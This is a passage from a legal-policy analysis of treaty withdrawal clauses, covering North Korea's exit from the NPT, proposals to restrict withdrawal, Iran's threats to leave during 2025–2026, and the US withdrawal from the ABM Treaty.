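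Bunn and Timerbaev also argue that North Korea could not combine the old notice period with new grievances. If the 2003 letter only revived the 1993 notice, then the official reasons for leaving were still those of 1993, including a military exercise that had ended a decade earlier. To rely on the "axis of evil" speech, North Korea needed to give a new notice and wait another three months.

IAEA Director General Mohamed ElBaradei said on the day North Korea announced its withdrawal that a withdrawal could take effect only after three months, according to the Acronym Institute's *North Korea Announces Withdrawal from NPT, January 10*. In *North Korea's Withdrawal From the NPT* (2003), du Preez and Potter report that most observers expected the withdrawal to take effect on 10 April.

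Kirgis (2003) takes a more cautious view in *North Korea's Withdrawal from the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty*. Under Article X, a state promises to give notice, but the text does not clearly make notice a condition of withdrawal. A state that breaks the promise might therefore leave the treaty immediately but owe reparation to anyone harmed by the short notice. The ICJ later treated France's failure to give Djibouti reasons in much the same way. For North Korea, the disagreement soon lost most of its importance because the three-month notice period had run out by April in any case.

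### Did the reasons meet the clause?

Bunn and Timerbaev conclude that North Korea's stated reasons did not meet the treaty's requirements for withdrawal in either 1993 or 2003. Team Spirit was one of many military exercises, and the United States had withdrawn its nuclear weapons from South Korea in 1991. They also argue that the inspectors' alleged bias was unrelated to the treaty's subject matter.

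The argument that North Korea's reasons were unrelated to the NPT's subject is stronger for the military exercise than for the inspections. Safeguards are used to check that parties keep the treaty's central promise, so a complaint about them is surely related to its subject. A government that believes a rival is rehearsing a nuclear attack also has a complaint related to nuclear weapons, and North Korea maintained that the American weapons had never left South Korea. Kirgis goes further and argues that it doesn't matter whether the allegations were objectively true, because Article X lets each party decide for itself. He accepts that customary law arguably requires the decision to be in good faith, but the NPT has no procedure for testing that. Under the light review that the ICJ applied to France's reasons, North Korea's would probably count as related to the treaty's subject.

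Good faith is the harder test for North Korea to meet. The event it called extraordinary was the IAEA's use of a power that North Korea had accepted less than a year earlier, and the agency used it because of discrepancies in North Korea's own declaration. The withdrawal came 15 days after the board's demand, so the stated grounds look like a pretext for keeping inspectors out. But a government can hide plutonium and still sincerely fear an attack, and nobody outside Pyongyang could establish which motive was decisive. Ahlström finds none of North Korea's arguments persuasive and observes that having to state them did not restrain it.

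### May a state leave while it is in breach?

Article X does not require a withdrawing state to have complied with the treaty. The IAEA's board found North Korea in breach of its safeguards agreement in April 1993 and again in February 2003. Unlike the Vienna Convention, Article X does not bar a state from relying on a change of circumstances that its own breach caused. Germany suggested in 2004 that the parties agree to bar withdrawal by states in breach, which also implies that the text did not clearly do so.

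The NPT is better read as allowing a state in breach to withdraw while leaving it responsible for what it did as a member. Barring withdrawal would prevent a state caught cheating from escaping inspections by leaving the treaty. But the validity of every disputed withdrawal would then depend on whether the state had complied, and the NPT has no tribunal to decide that.

### Why nobody has ruled on North Korea's status

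At the NPT's 2005 review conference, the chair set North Korea's nameplate aside instead of displaying it among the members'. Five years later, UN documents still listed the country as a party but noted that its status was uncertain. The International Peace Institute's *North Korea and the NPT* offers several explanations for leaving the question unsettled. If North Korea comes back, it may be better not to have recorded an official withdrawal as a precedent. If the parties accept that it left, they must either punish it for using a right that Article X grants or do nothing, which would suggest that a state may prepare a weapons programme inside the treaty and then leave. Acceptance would also create a new category of state, a former member with nuclear weapons.

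Avoiding a ruling has been useful to diplomats. In 2005 the G8 governments could call on North Korea to return to "full compliance with the NPT" without saying whether the treaty still bound it. But the next state that wants to leave can use the same legal arguments, including the claim that a state can suspend its notice of withdrawal and revive it years later, because no body with the power to issue a binding decision has rejected any of them.

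### The Security Council in 2003 and 2006

On 12 February 2003 the IAEA's board reported North Korea to the Council again. China and Russia objected to the Council's involvement. On 8 April China held up a critical statement, saying it would complicate diplomacy. The Council met in private on 9 April, the day before most governments expected the withdrawal to take effect. It adopted no measure, and its president told reporters afterwards that members had "expressed their concern".

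China's opposition was one of several reasons the Security Council did not act. Du Preez and Potter note that the United States had helped to get the subject onto the agenda but did not press for action. The Council was divided over the war in Iraq, and North Korea had warned that it would treat sanctions as a declaration of war. Brazil had objected in 1968 that states outside the treaty would help to decide such cases, and Pakistan, which was outside the NPT, now had a seat on the Council. Some reports also linked Pakistan to North Korea's missile and enrichment work.

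Bunn and Timerbaev argue that the Council could have delayed or even prevented the withdrawal if it had found a threat to the peace. Article X requires that the Council be notified of a withdrawal, but the Council's power to act comes from the UN Charter, and using it requires nine votes and no veto from a permanent member.

Negotiations continued outside the Council, and from August 2003 they involved six governments, including China and the United States. In February 2005 North Korea said that it had nuclear weapons. That September it promised to give them up and return to the NPT, but the agreement soon broke down. In October 2006 it carried out its first nuclear test, with a yield that analysts put below one kiloton. The Council then adopted Resolution 1718, three years and nine months after the letter of withdrawal. The resolution imposed sanctions and banned trade in certain goods under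 Chapter VII of the Charter, which allows binding measures.

### What North Korea took with it

Under Article 26 of its safeguards agreement, North Korea had to accept inspections only while it was a party to the NPT. Leaving the treaty therefore ended the IAEA's right under the agreement to monitor the reactor, the separation plant and the stored spent fuel, all of which remained in place.

Withdrawal matters because the NPT lets members acquire much of what they need to build a bomb. Bunn and Rhinelander explain that governments have usually read the treaty as allowing members to produce plutonium and highly enriched uranium, provided that they declare the material, accept inspections and do not make weapons from it. A member can lawfully build up the necessary material and skills, give three months' notice of withdrawal, and then use them without inspectors present. Analysts estimated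 that the fuel North Korea unloaded from its reactor in 2005 could have yielded enough plutonium for one to three bombs.

North Korea is an imperfect example of a state that exploited its membership. Soviet institutes had trained its engineers since the 1950s, and its research reactor dated from the 1960s, long before it joined. It copied its main reactor from a published British design and probably fuelled it largely with its own uranium. Under the treaty it gained mostly time, along with the spent fuel and the separation plant. A country that relied on foreign suppliers, who sell more readily to NPT members, could take much more with it when it withdrew.

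### The wording, the notice period or the response?

Stricter wording in the withdrawal clause would probably have changed little. Egypt's proposal would have required North Korea to show that another party had broken the treaty, but North Korea's 1993 statement already accused the United States of failing to meet its NPT obligations. North Korea would have used the same accusation to satisfy Egypt's requirement, and still nobody could have ruled on it.

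The notice period worked fairly well. In 1993 it gave the United States three months to negotiate, and North Korea did not leave. In 2003 North Korea tried to skip the notice period, but most governments counted the three months anyway. The UN Security Council did not meet until the last day.

The main failure was in how the Security Council and the United States responded. In 1993 the Council expressed no view on North Korea's stated reasons, and the United States accepted a suspension of the withdrawal when it needed a retraction. In 2003 the Council could have ordered North Korea to keep accepting safeguards whatever its status under the treaty. North Korea probably would not have obeyed, since it tested a second bomb in 2009 despite the sanctions of 2006. Only the 1994 bargain, which offered it something for staying, restrained it for years. But a prompt order would at least have made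 every refusal to admit inspectors a new breach.

Under the safeguards agreement, inspections ended automatically when North Korea left the treaty. North Korea therefore only needed the Council to do nothing, which China could ensure with its veto. If safeguards had continued until the Council agreed to end them, the same deadlock would have kept North Korea bound by them.

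## Proposals to make leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty harder, and Iran's threat to leave

After North Korea's exit, governments and arms control lawyers looked for ways to make Article X of the NPT harder to abuse. Amending the treaty would require the approval of many states, including all five nuclear powers it recognizes. Most proposals therefore keep the text and try to change what happens to a state and its nuclear material once it gives notice. The Security Council adopted weak versions of some of these proposals in 2009. Iran may become the first test, because its politicians have repeatedly threatened to leave since Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025.

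### Five ways to raise the cost of leaving

The mildest proposal is that the Security Council should take up every notice of withdrawal at once. Mohamed ElBaradei, the IAEA's director general, suggested that a notice "should prompt an automatic review". A panel of former presidents and ministers, appointed by the UN secretary-general, wanted inspectors to check immediately whether the departing state had kept the treaty, on the Council's orders if necessary. Bunn and Rhinelander proposed that the Council announce in advance that it would examine whether any withdrawal was aimed at making nuclear weapons. They argue that states agreed to such scrutiny when they joined, because Article X requires a withdrawing state to send its reasons to the Council. That reading goes slightly beyond the text, which requires states to inform the Council but not to obtain its permission.

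Another proposal would keep a former member liable for breaches it committed before it left. France argued for this in 2004, and the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, wanted the Council to declare it a principle. It is the least controversial of the proposals because Article 70 of the Vienna Convention already contains much the same rule. A declaration would mainly stop a state from claiming that leaving had ended its liability.

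France also proposed that the Council be able to forbid a departing state to use nuclear materials, facilities and technology it had acquired from others as a party, and that the state should return them to the suppliers. In 2008 the United States and South Korea made a similar proposal and called on all countries to stop nuclear cooperation with any state that left. Germany wanted to restrict even "know-how" to peaceful uses, though inspectors can't do much about what an engineer has learned. Bunn and Rhinelander point out that such rules would also protect the suppliers, who might otherwise find that they had helped to build a bomb in violation of their own NPT obligations.

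Luxembourg's version would have kept everything nuclear that the state already had under IAEA safeguards after withdrawal, whoever had supplied it. For North Korea, this would have mattered more than returning imports, because the country had copied its main reactor from a published design. It would also matter more for Iran, which enriched its uranium in its own plants.

The most ambitious proposal is a standing Security Council resolution, adopted before anyone knows which state will leave next. A group of experts organized by Stanford and Princeton universities suggested an early form of it. Pierre Goldschmidt, who ran the IAEA's safeguards department when North Korea left, published a detailed version in January 2020. Ford, in *Deterring or Dissuading NPT Withdrawal*, reports that Goldschmidt thought it "impossible" to deny the right to leave, but not to discourage its use. The binding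 resolution he proposed would do three things:

- give the IAEA wider powers of inspection in any state that it finds in breach of its safeguards agreement;
- keep a departing state's most sensitive plants, those that enrich uranium or separate plutonium, under "irreversible" safeguards;
- forbid the state to make weapons with materials and facilities that had been under safeguards.

The resolution would also classify any announcement of withdrawal as a threat to international peace, a finding the Council must make before it can impose binding measures. Under Goldschmidt's narrower alternative, a notice of withdrawal would count as a threat only if the IAEA had already found the state in breach.

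Under a standing resolution, any permanent member of the Security Council could veto an attempt to end inspections in a state that leaves the treaty. The veto would then work against the departing state, whereas in 2003 it protected North Korea. New sanctions would still need a new vote.

### What the Security Council adopted in 2009

Resolution 1887 is the only formal result of these proposals, and Ford calls it non-binding. On nuclear exports, the Security Council only "encouraged" suppliers to secure the return of their goods if the buyer left the NPT, and "urged" states to make permanent safeguards a condition of supply. It also undertook to address any notice of withdrawal without delay, and affirmed that a state remains responsible for violations it committed before leaving.

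| Proposal | Who would have to agree | Result by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt Council review of each notice | The Council | The Council promised it in Resolution 1887, but nobody has tested the promise |
| Liability for earlier breaches | Nobody, since the law of treaties already provides for it | The Council affirmed it |
| Return of imported equipment and material | Suppliers and buyers, or the Council | The Council encouraged it |
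| Safeguards that outlast membership | Suppliers and buyers, or the Council | The Council urged it for exports only |
| Standing binding resolution | Nine Council members, with no veto | Recommended only |

The export conditions are the most practical of these proposals because they need neither a treaty amendment nor a Security Council vote. The buyer accepts permanent safeguards in the supply contract, so it cannot later object that the terms changed. Goldschmidt wanted the Nuclear Suppliers Group, through which exporting countries coordinate their rules, to require such a clause before any nuclear transfer. But a supply contract covers only what a state buys, and the states that cause the most concern tend to build much of their nuclear equipment themselves.

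### Objections and replies

The main opposition to making withdrawal harder has come from the Non-Aligned Movement, a large bloc of mostly developing countries. Its members generally regard the NPT as unequal because it lets five states keep nuclear weapons while all others give them up. In return, the five promised to pursue disarmament, and many non-aligned governments believe they have broken that promise. Some also regard the 1995 decision to make the treaty permanent as a further bargain that depended on disarmament. On this view, restricting withdrawal would further bind states that had kept their commitments, even though the nuclear powers had not. It would also let the Security Council, where those five powers hold vetoes, change a sovereign right in a treaty that other governments had ratified.

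Ford, a senior American non-proliferation official until January 2021, rejects most of this. He replies that states without nuclear weapons have the most to lose if a neighbour acquires them, and that supporters of the proposals usually want to deter only states caught in a violation. The Council also has some precedent for setting general rules. In 1992 the leaders of its members declared the spread of weapons of mass destruction a threat to international peace, and in 2004 it adopted Resolution 1540 to help keep such weapons from terrorists. These replies are fairly persuasive about the purpose of the proposals, but they don't answer the complaint about who would enforce them.

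Ford concedes that it is unfair to change the terms of a treaty after countries have signed it with an express right to leave. He also accepts that a withdrawal could be justified, for example if American alliances collapsed and Poland or South Korea faced an overwhelming invasion. In support, he cites the ICJ's 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, which he reads as permitting their use when a state's survival is at stake, but the Court said it could not decide whether such use would be lawful. His example doesn't depend on that reading. A rule that punished every withdrawal would also punish a state in the kind of emergency the clause exists for.

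Making withdrawal harder might also discourage states from joining a treaty. This hardly matters for the NPT now, since it has 191 parties and very few states remain outside, but it matters more for a new treaty. In 1963, American negotiators needed a withdrawal clause to get the test ban through the Senate. The Senate might have rejected the treaty if that clause had let the Security Council decide how a departing state could use its own laboratories.

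Ford argues that the Council has not gone further because Russia and China tolerate proliferation that mainly troubles the United States, and so prefer to let governments such as Iran's keep the option of withdrawing. He infers this from their conduct, and he is a former official of a rival government, but China's protection of North Korea in 1993 and 2003 is consistent with his argument.

### Iran's threats since June 2025

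Iran ratified the NPT in 1970 and has hinted for at least two decades that it might leave. Bunn and Rhinelander noted in 2005 that Iranian negotiators sometimes told European governments that Iran would follow North Korea out of the treaty if pressed too hard.

The threats became more frequent when Israel and the United States attacked Iran's nuclear facilities in June 2025. On 16 June the foreign ministry's spokesman said that parliament was preparing a bill to leave the treaty, but that Iran still opposed weapons of mass destruction, according to a Reuters report in The Star, *Iran foreign ministry says parliament is preparing bill to leave NPT* (2025). In July Iran's president instead signed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA. Any future inspection would need the approval of the Supreme National Security Council, which coordinates Iran's security policy, according to another Reuters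 report in The Irish Times, *Iran committed to Non-Proliferation Treaty, says foreign minister* (2025).

Britain, France and Germany then triggered the return of UN sanctions, citing Iran's violations of the 2015 nuclear deal. Two days before the sanctions took effect on 28 September, President Masoud Pezeshkian said that Iran would not leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty over them (*Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*, Arms Control Today). The day after they took effect, a parliamentary spokesman said that a committee had agreed on a draft law to exit the treaty. The dpa report *Iran takes first steps to exit Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* (Ghana News Agency, 2025) added that the draft was not on parliament's agenda and that withdrawal would need the approval of the Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei.

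On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, and a wider war followed. A month later a member of parliament, Malek Shariati, introduced another bill to leave the treaty. The bill would also repeal the law implementing the 2015 deal and support new agreements with partner countries on peaceful nuclear technology, according to *Iran Threatens to Withdraw from the NPT* (Flatoff, 2026). Its sponsors wanted an accelerated procedure, but parliament had stopped meeting in person because of the strikes. The Guardian Council, which can veto legislation, would also have to approve the bill.

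On 18 June the United States and Iran signed a memorandum on ending the war, but the 60 days set aside for talks ran out in August without a final agreement. In September Mohsen Rezaei, secretary of the Supreme National Security Council, said that Iran had not decided whether to leave the treaty, that the decision would depend on American behaviour, and that Iran still followed the late Khamenei's religious decree against nuclear weapons (Xinhua, *Iran's decision on NPT withdrawal depends on U.S. behavior*, 2026). On 20 September the Iranian state broadcaster reported that lawmakers seeking withdrawal had sent a bill to parliament's leadership (Press TV, *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board*, 2026).

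By November, several bills to withdraw from the treaty were on the Iranian parliament's register. Ebrahim Azizi, who chairs parliament's national security committee, said that parliament would act urgently once the country's authorities reached agreement (RIA Novosti, *Иран подготовил несколько законопроектов о выходе из ДНЯО, заявил депутат*, 23 November 2026). Mohsen Rezaei had earlier said that Iran might leave if the fighting resumed. Iran was still deciding. No news agency had reported a notice to the Security Council under Article X, and the three-month notice period had not begun.

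### The 2026 review conference

The NPT's parties had an opportunity to respond when they met in New York from 27 April to 22 May 2026. The United Nations had listed "measures to address withdrawal from the Treaty" among the subjects it expected them to consider. They adopted nothing on withdrawal, or on any other matter of substance. It was their third review conference in a row to end without an agreed document.

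The main obstacle to agreement at the 2026 review conference was a dispute over Iran's conduct as a treaty member. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, report that the United States insisted the draft include a line stating that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. Iran rejected the line and objected that negotiators had dropped an earlier passage condemning the attacks on its facilities. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, concluded that there was no consensus and did not put the draft to the delegates.

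The last draft also omitted North Korea, the only state to have used Article X, apparently because Russia objected. Earlier drafts had mentioned its nuclear programme. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) summarises the last draft's themes as disarmament, non-proliferation, the Middle East, peaceful uses and the review process, and that summary does not mention withdrawal. The next review conference is due in 2031. Because these conferences work by consensus, a state considering withdrawal can help block any rule about it.

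### Would the attacks justify withdrawal?

The 2025 and 2026 attacks on Iran fit Article X's phrase "extraordinary events, related to the subject matter of this Treaty" better than anything North Korea cited. Two nuclear-armed states bombed facilities that a state without nuclear weapons had placed under safeguards, and one of them, the United States, is a depositary of the treaty. Iran was actually attacked, whereas North Korea complained of a military exercise.

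An event can be related to the NPT's subject without breaching the treaty, and the negotiators declined to make a breach the condition for leaving. So the attacks could be related to the treaty's subject even if the NPT doesn't promise its members protection from attack and the legality of the strikes is therefore a matter for the UN Charter.

Iran's own record is a more serious difficulty. The IAEA's board had found it in breach of its safeguards agreement, and it had enriched about 440 kilograms of uranium to 60%, a short technical step from weapons grade. The attackers could say Iran had helped create the emergency it relied on. Article X does not exclude emergencies that a state helped create, so Iran's record would count mainly as evidence about its good faith.

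Iranian politicians have also weakened the claim that the attacks have made membership intolerable by offering other reasons to leave. A parliamentary spokesman called withdrawal the "best response" to American economic pressure, and had earlier complained that membership "has had no benefit for us". Mohsen Rezaei's terms for ending the war included the release of frozen assets and an end to the American naval blockade. If Iran would stay in return for money, the claim is harder to believe. Still, a government may sincerely fear another attack and bargain at the same time, and the official notice could leave out any mention of money.

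Before these attacks, Ford argued that no country had made a serious case for leaving. Iran could now make one, which is a problem for the tougher proposals. Under Goldschmidt's broad version, Iran's notice would automatically count as a threat to peace even if an American attack had prompted it, and the United States could veto any attempt to lift the consequences. The narrower version would probably apply to Iran too, because of the IAEA board's finding. Luxembourg's idea is easier to defend in this case, since Iran could leave without punishment while inspectors continued to account for its uranium.

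Rules about withdrawal cannot preserve inspections that have already stopped. Iran is still a party to the NPT and owes IAEA inspectors access, but since the June 2025 strikes the agency has been unable to verify the location of much of Iran's uranium enriched to 60%.

### How an unused threat works

Iran has limited inspections while remaining a member, which has given it much of what North Korea gained by leaving. Shahin Modarres, a security analyst interviewed in DW's *Will Iran withdraw from nuclear non-proliferation treaty?* (2026), argues that this ambiguity is more useful to Iran than a formal exit, which would turn a dispute over compliance into "an explicit declaration of intent". Behrooz Bayat, a former IAEA consultant, expects other governments would take withdrawal as a sign that Iran wanted at least the option of a bomb. The three-month notice period would then give Israel and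 the United States time to prepare another attack. Iran might also find it harder to continue civilian nuclear cooperation with Russia, which is involved in the Bushehr power plant.

A threat to leave has fewer of these drawbacks. Other governments know that Iran can lawfully give notice without anyone's permission, and they fear losing what remains of the inspection system, so they have a reason to offer Iran something to stay. The parliamentary procedure also lets Iran increase the pressure gradually. Members can draft a bill, register it, ask for it to be treated as urgent and debate it, and the leadership can halt the process at any point without retracting a formal notice. Once Iran left, it would have nothing further to threaten under the treaty and would face all the consequences at once.

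Iran's threat to leave has achieved little so far. European governments restored the UN sanctions in September 2025 despite the exit bill announced that June, and the United States and Israel attacked again in February 2026. In June 2026 Iran did get a memorandum on ending the war, but its missile attacks on American bases and its increasing control over the Strait of Hormuz probably contributed more to that than the bill did. Each time Iran threatens to leave and doesn't, its next threat also becomes a little less believable. In November Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026) suggested that the US midterm elections had made a new full-scale attack less likely for now, which makes Mohsen Rezaei's condition for leaving less likely to be met.

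A standing resolution would reduce this leverage, because a state would gain less by leaving if inspections had to continue anyway. But the resolution could also turn a bargaining move into a military crisis if a withdrawal notice triggered a finding of a threat to peace. That would leave less room for talks like those that kept North Korea in the treaty in 1993.

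## The United States' withdrawal from the ABM Treaty

In December 2001 the United States invoked a supreme-interests clause to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which it had signed with the Soviet Union in 1972. It gave notice, stated its reasons, waited the required six months and left on 13 June 2002. Russia called the decision a mistake but did not dispute its legality.

### Why the treaty limited defences

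An anti-ballistic missile system uses radars and interceptor missiles to destroy incoming missiles. During the Cold War, each superpower deterred the other by keeping enough nuclear missiles to retaliate after an attack. If one side built a defence that could stop most of that retaliation, the other would have reason to build more missiles to overwhelm it, and both would spend more without becoming safer. The treaty's preamble calls limits on defences "a substantial factor in curbing the race in strategic offensive arms".

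The University of Minnesota Human Rights Library's *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet* (1972) barred each country from defending its whole territory. Each could protect two areas, one around its capital and one around a field of missile silos, with at most 100 interceptors in each. A 1974 protocol reduced the limit to one area per country. The Soviet Union defended Moscow, while the United States chose a missile field in North Dakota and dismantled the system within months of deploying it. The treaty banned even the testing of defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land.

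The drafters expected circumstances to change. They created a Standing Consultative Commission where the two governments could discuss "possible changes in the strategic situation", allowed either side to propose amendments, and required a joint review every five years.

### Article XV

The treaty was "of unlimited duration", but Article XV let a party withdraw "if it decides that extraordinary events related to the subject matter" had jeopardized its supreme interests. It had to give the other party six months' notice and state the events it regarded as jeopardizing those interests, but nobody had authority to review its decision. The wording is almost the same as the NPT's, except that the NPT also requires notice to the UN Security Council.

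Before signing, the United States tried to specify one event that would justify withdrawal. On 9 May 1972 its chief negotiator, Gerard Smith, told the Soviet delegation that failure to agree on fuller limits on offensive arms within five years could jeopardize American supreme interests and would be "a basis for withdrawal". The Federation of American Scientists' *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements* (1972) lists this as a unilateral statement, so the Soviet Union had not accepted it. The five years passed without such an agreement, but the United States stayed in the treaty.

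### From reinterpretation to withdrawal

For most of the treaty's life, American governments that disliked its limits tried to work around them. In 1983 President Reagan launched a programme to destroy Soviet missiles in flight, partly from space (Penney, 2002, *Is that Legal?*). In October 1985 his administration adopted a "broad" interpretation of the treaty that would have permitted tests of space-based systems using new technology. The Soviet Union and many senators rejected this interpretation, and the Clinton administration later returned to the narrower one. By 2000 Clinton's officials were trying to negotiate amendments that would allow a limited national missile defence (Bleek, 2000, *Russia Ratifies START II, Extension Protocol; ABM-Related Agreements Also Approved*).

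George W. Bush took office in January 2001 with larger ambitions for missile defence, and in a speech on 1 May he said the country should "leave behind the constraints" of the treaty. Rusten (2010), in *U.S. Withdrawal from the Antiballistic Missile Treaty*, judges that Bush's missile defence plans already meant withdrawal "in all likelihood". Kirgis (2001), in *Proposed Missile Defenses and the ABM Treaty*, reports that by August John Bolton, the under secretary of state for arms control, was indicating that the United States might invoke Article XV if Russia did not agree to changes within months.

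After the terrorist attacks of 11 September, the two governments kept talking but did not reach an agreement. Russian Life's *U.S. Withdrawal from the ABM Treaty*, a magazine account based on press reports, says that President Vladimir Putin offered in Shanghai on 21 October to allow American missile tests for a fixed period if Russia could observe them and had some right of approval. The United States found this unacceptable. In early November, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld told Putin in Moscow that the United States had no choice but to withdraw. Rumsfeld also discussed with Putin's security adviser whether to announce the withdrawal before or after Putin's upcoming visit to the United States.

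On 12 November Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, told Russian officials in New York that the United States would leave the treaty unless it got complete freedom to develop its defences. Foreign Minister Igor Ivanov asked what Rice thought the chances were that Russia would accept "a deal like that". Rice answered that it was a good deal for Russia. The summit that followed at Bush's Texas ranch produced headlines reading "No progress on ABM Treaty". Feulner (2001) recalled them a month later in *Requiem for a Relic*, which celebrated the withdrawal. Putin said afterwards that Russia had also turned down repeated American proposals to leave the treaty together.

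On 13 December 2001 the United States sent notice of withdrawal to Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine, the four successor states that had Soviet missile defence installations on their territory.

### Did the reasons fit the clause?

The notice said that since 1972 a number of states and non-state groups had acquired or sought weapons of mass destruction, and that it had "recently been demonstrated" that some of them were prepared to use such weapons against the United States. It added that several states were developing long-range missiles to deliver them. The United States had therefore concluded that it must build defences for its territory, its forces abroad and its allies. The notice did not identify the states, groups or missiles, and it referred to the September attacks only indirectly.

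President Bush (2001) said in *Remarks Announcing the United States Withdrawal From the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty* that the September 11 attacks had shown that the greatest threats now came from terrorists and "rogue states", and that the treaty "hinders" the government's efforts to protect Americans from them.

Hostile states' missile programmes are clearly related to the subject of a treaty on missile defence. It is less clear that they were extraordinary events, since the notice describes a trend over three decades, or that they had already put American interests in jeopardy, since the programmes were still under way. Christol (2002), in *International Agreements of Unlimited Duration*, accepted that nobody had fully proved that these states had the ability or the will to attack, but thought caution justified acting. The best argument for the administration is that missile defences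 take years to build. A government that waited until a hostile missile could reach it would have no defence ready, so its interests may be in jeopardy well before the missile is finished.

The September attacks fit the clause less well. The hijackers used airliners, and Russian officials pointed out that such a low-tech attack undermined the case for an expensive missile shield. The attacks were relevant mainly as evidence of intent. Senator Jesse Helms, whom Christol quotes, argued that deterrence alone could no longer protect the country from tyrants and terrorists who are hard to target and care little for human life. His argument gives a reason to worry more about such people having a missile, but it doesn't show that anyone was closer to getting one.

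The timing also supports the critics' case. Four months before the attacks, Bush had called for leaving the treaty's constraints behind, and Bolton had already pointed to Article XV. Critics also cited a September 1999 campaign speech in which, they said, Bush had proposed getting rid of the treaty. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation (2017) describes the purpose of the withdrawal simply as developing and deploying the Ground-Based Midcourse Defense, an interceptor system that the treaty would have barred from protecting the whole country.

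The stated reasons for withdrawal could still be true even though the treaty stood in the way of a planned programme, because any serious defence against new missile threats would have conflicted with its ban on national missile defences. The administration probably believed in the threat and wanted the programme in any case, and the right to withdraw under Article XV did not depend on which came first.

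A better criticism is that the United States could have tried harder to get the treaty amended. The treaty already permitted some testing of fixed, land-based defences, and Putin had offered to allow more. But his offer was temporary, gave Russia some control over the tests and did not cover deployment. An administration that took the threat seriously could reasonably refuse it, and Article XV did not require a party to seek an amendment before withdrawing.

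International lawyers debated the clause that summer in replies published with Kirgis's article. André de Hoogh recalled that in 1993 the United States had questioned whether North Korea's reasons for leaving the NPT were extraordinary events. He asked why the most powerful state in the world should be able to make a claim of danger that it would not accept from a small state. He and another lawyer, Cédric van Assche, thought a court with jurisdiction could decide whether such events had occurred. David Sloss, who had taken part in the American deliberations over North Korea, replied that governments had put political pressure on North Korea but had not denied its right to judge its own supreme interests.

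Van Assche's argument resembles the WTO panel's later ruling that a tribunal can decide whether there is an emergency under the GATT. The argument is weaker for the ABM Treaty, because the words "if it decides that" apply to the entire condition, as they do in the NPT. De Hoogh's complaint about consistency is harder to dismiss. The American reasons were more closely related to the treaty's subject than North Korea's were, but each state alone judged whether its reasons were good enough.

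No court was going to settle the matter, because the United States had withdrawn its general acceptance of the ICJ's jurisdiction. If a court had applied the light good faith review that the ICJ later used for France, the argument about missiles would almost certainly have passed, because the clause covers that kind of danger and the United States did want the defences it said it needed. Penney cites Secretary of State Dean Rusk's assurance to senators in 1963, when the clause was new, that a country could not leave over "frivolous or unrelated matters". The American reasons easily met that low standard.

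### Had the treaty already lapsed?

Some American politicians and lawyers thought the United States did not need Article XV, because its treaty partner had ceased to exist in 1991. In 1998 the chairmen of the two congressional committees on foreign affairs wrote to President Clinton that if it was unclear whether Russia was bound, it should also be unclear whether the United States was. The lawyer David Rivkin told a Senate hearing in 1999 that the Soviet collapse had made it impossible to perform the treaty as originally agreed. Two Justice Department lawyers, Yoo and Delahunty (2001), wrote in *Authority of the President to Suspend Certain Provisions of the ABM Treaty* that one could argue this "with considerable force".

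Müllerson, in *The ABM Treaty*, replies that such views rest on a misreading of elementary rules about what happens to treaties when a state breaks up. The conduct of the United States and Russia supports him, since both continued to treat the ABM Treaty as binding. In 1997 the United States signed a memorandum recognizing Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine as joint successors to the Soviet Union's obligations. The memorandum never took effect, partly because Clinton did not send it to the Senate. But negotiating over who belonged to the treaty would have been odd if it no longer existed, and giving six months' notice of withdrawal would have been even odder.

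The notice mentioned the end of the Soviet Union only as background. Kirgis had expected the administration to rely on changed circumstances under the Vienna Convention, but it used Article XV, which was easier.

### Who may invoke the clause at home?

Article XV gives the decision to a "Party" without specifying who decides on that country's behalf. The US Constitution allows the president to make treaties with the Senate's consent but does not address ending them.

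Yoo and Delahunty's memorandum of 15 November 2001 responded to a White House question about whether the president could suspend parts of the ABM Treaty to allow missile defence tests, with or without Russia's agreement. They concluded that he could in either case. They argued that the Constitution gives the president general executive power, including power over treaties, and that the Senate's consent is a limited exception that applies only to making them. In their view, the president therefore keeps the power to end a treaty, which includes the lesser power to suspend it. They added that the president could use this power whether or not the suspension complied with international law. On this reading, domestic law allowed a president to stop observing the treaty without meeting the conditions of Article XV.

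Opponents argued that the president could not withdraw from the treaty alone, because the Constitution makes treaties, like statutes, part of the supreme law of the land, and a president cannot repeal a statute alone. The courts had faced the same dispute in 1979, when Senator Barry Goldwater and others sued President Carter for ending a defence treaty with Taiwan. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Withdrawal from the ABM Treaty* (2002), the trial court held that Congress had to take part. The appeals court disagreed, partly because the Taiwan treaty had an exit clause "without conditions". The Supreme Court then ordered the case dismissed, but no majority agreed on why. Four justices considered it a political question, and a fifth thought Congress had to object formally before a court could step in.

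The ABM Treaty's exit clause did set a condition, so the appeals court's reasoning applies to it less well. Thirty-two members of the House of Representatives, led by Dennis Kucinich, sued on 11 June 2002, two days before the withdrawal took effect. Bush had not asked either house of Congress for its consent, according to the court's opinion (vLex, *Kucinich v. Bush*). Judge John Bates dismissed the case on 30 December, more than six months after the treaty had ended. He held that any injury was to Congress as an institution, not to individual members, and that ending a treaty was a political question, particularly when Congress itself had not complained. Senator Russ Feingold had tried and failed to open a Senate debate in early June (The Nation, *Denied Permission to Sue, Feingold Still Pushes ABM Treaty Fight*). The plaintiffs decided not to appeal (Arms Control Association, 2003).

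The courts therefore never decided who holds the power to withdraw, and the president withdrew alone. A vote in Congress would probably have been the only realistic check on the administration's reasons, because the administration would have had to defend them to members who could block the withdrawal.

### Russia's response and the trigger in its START II law

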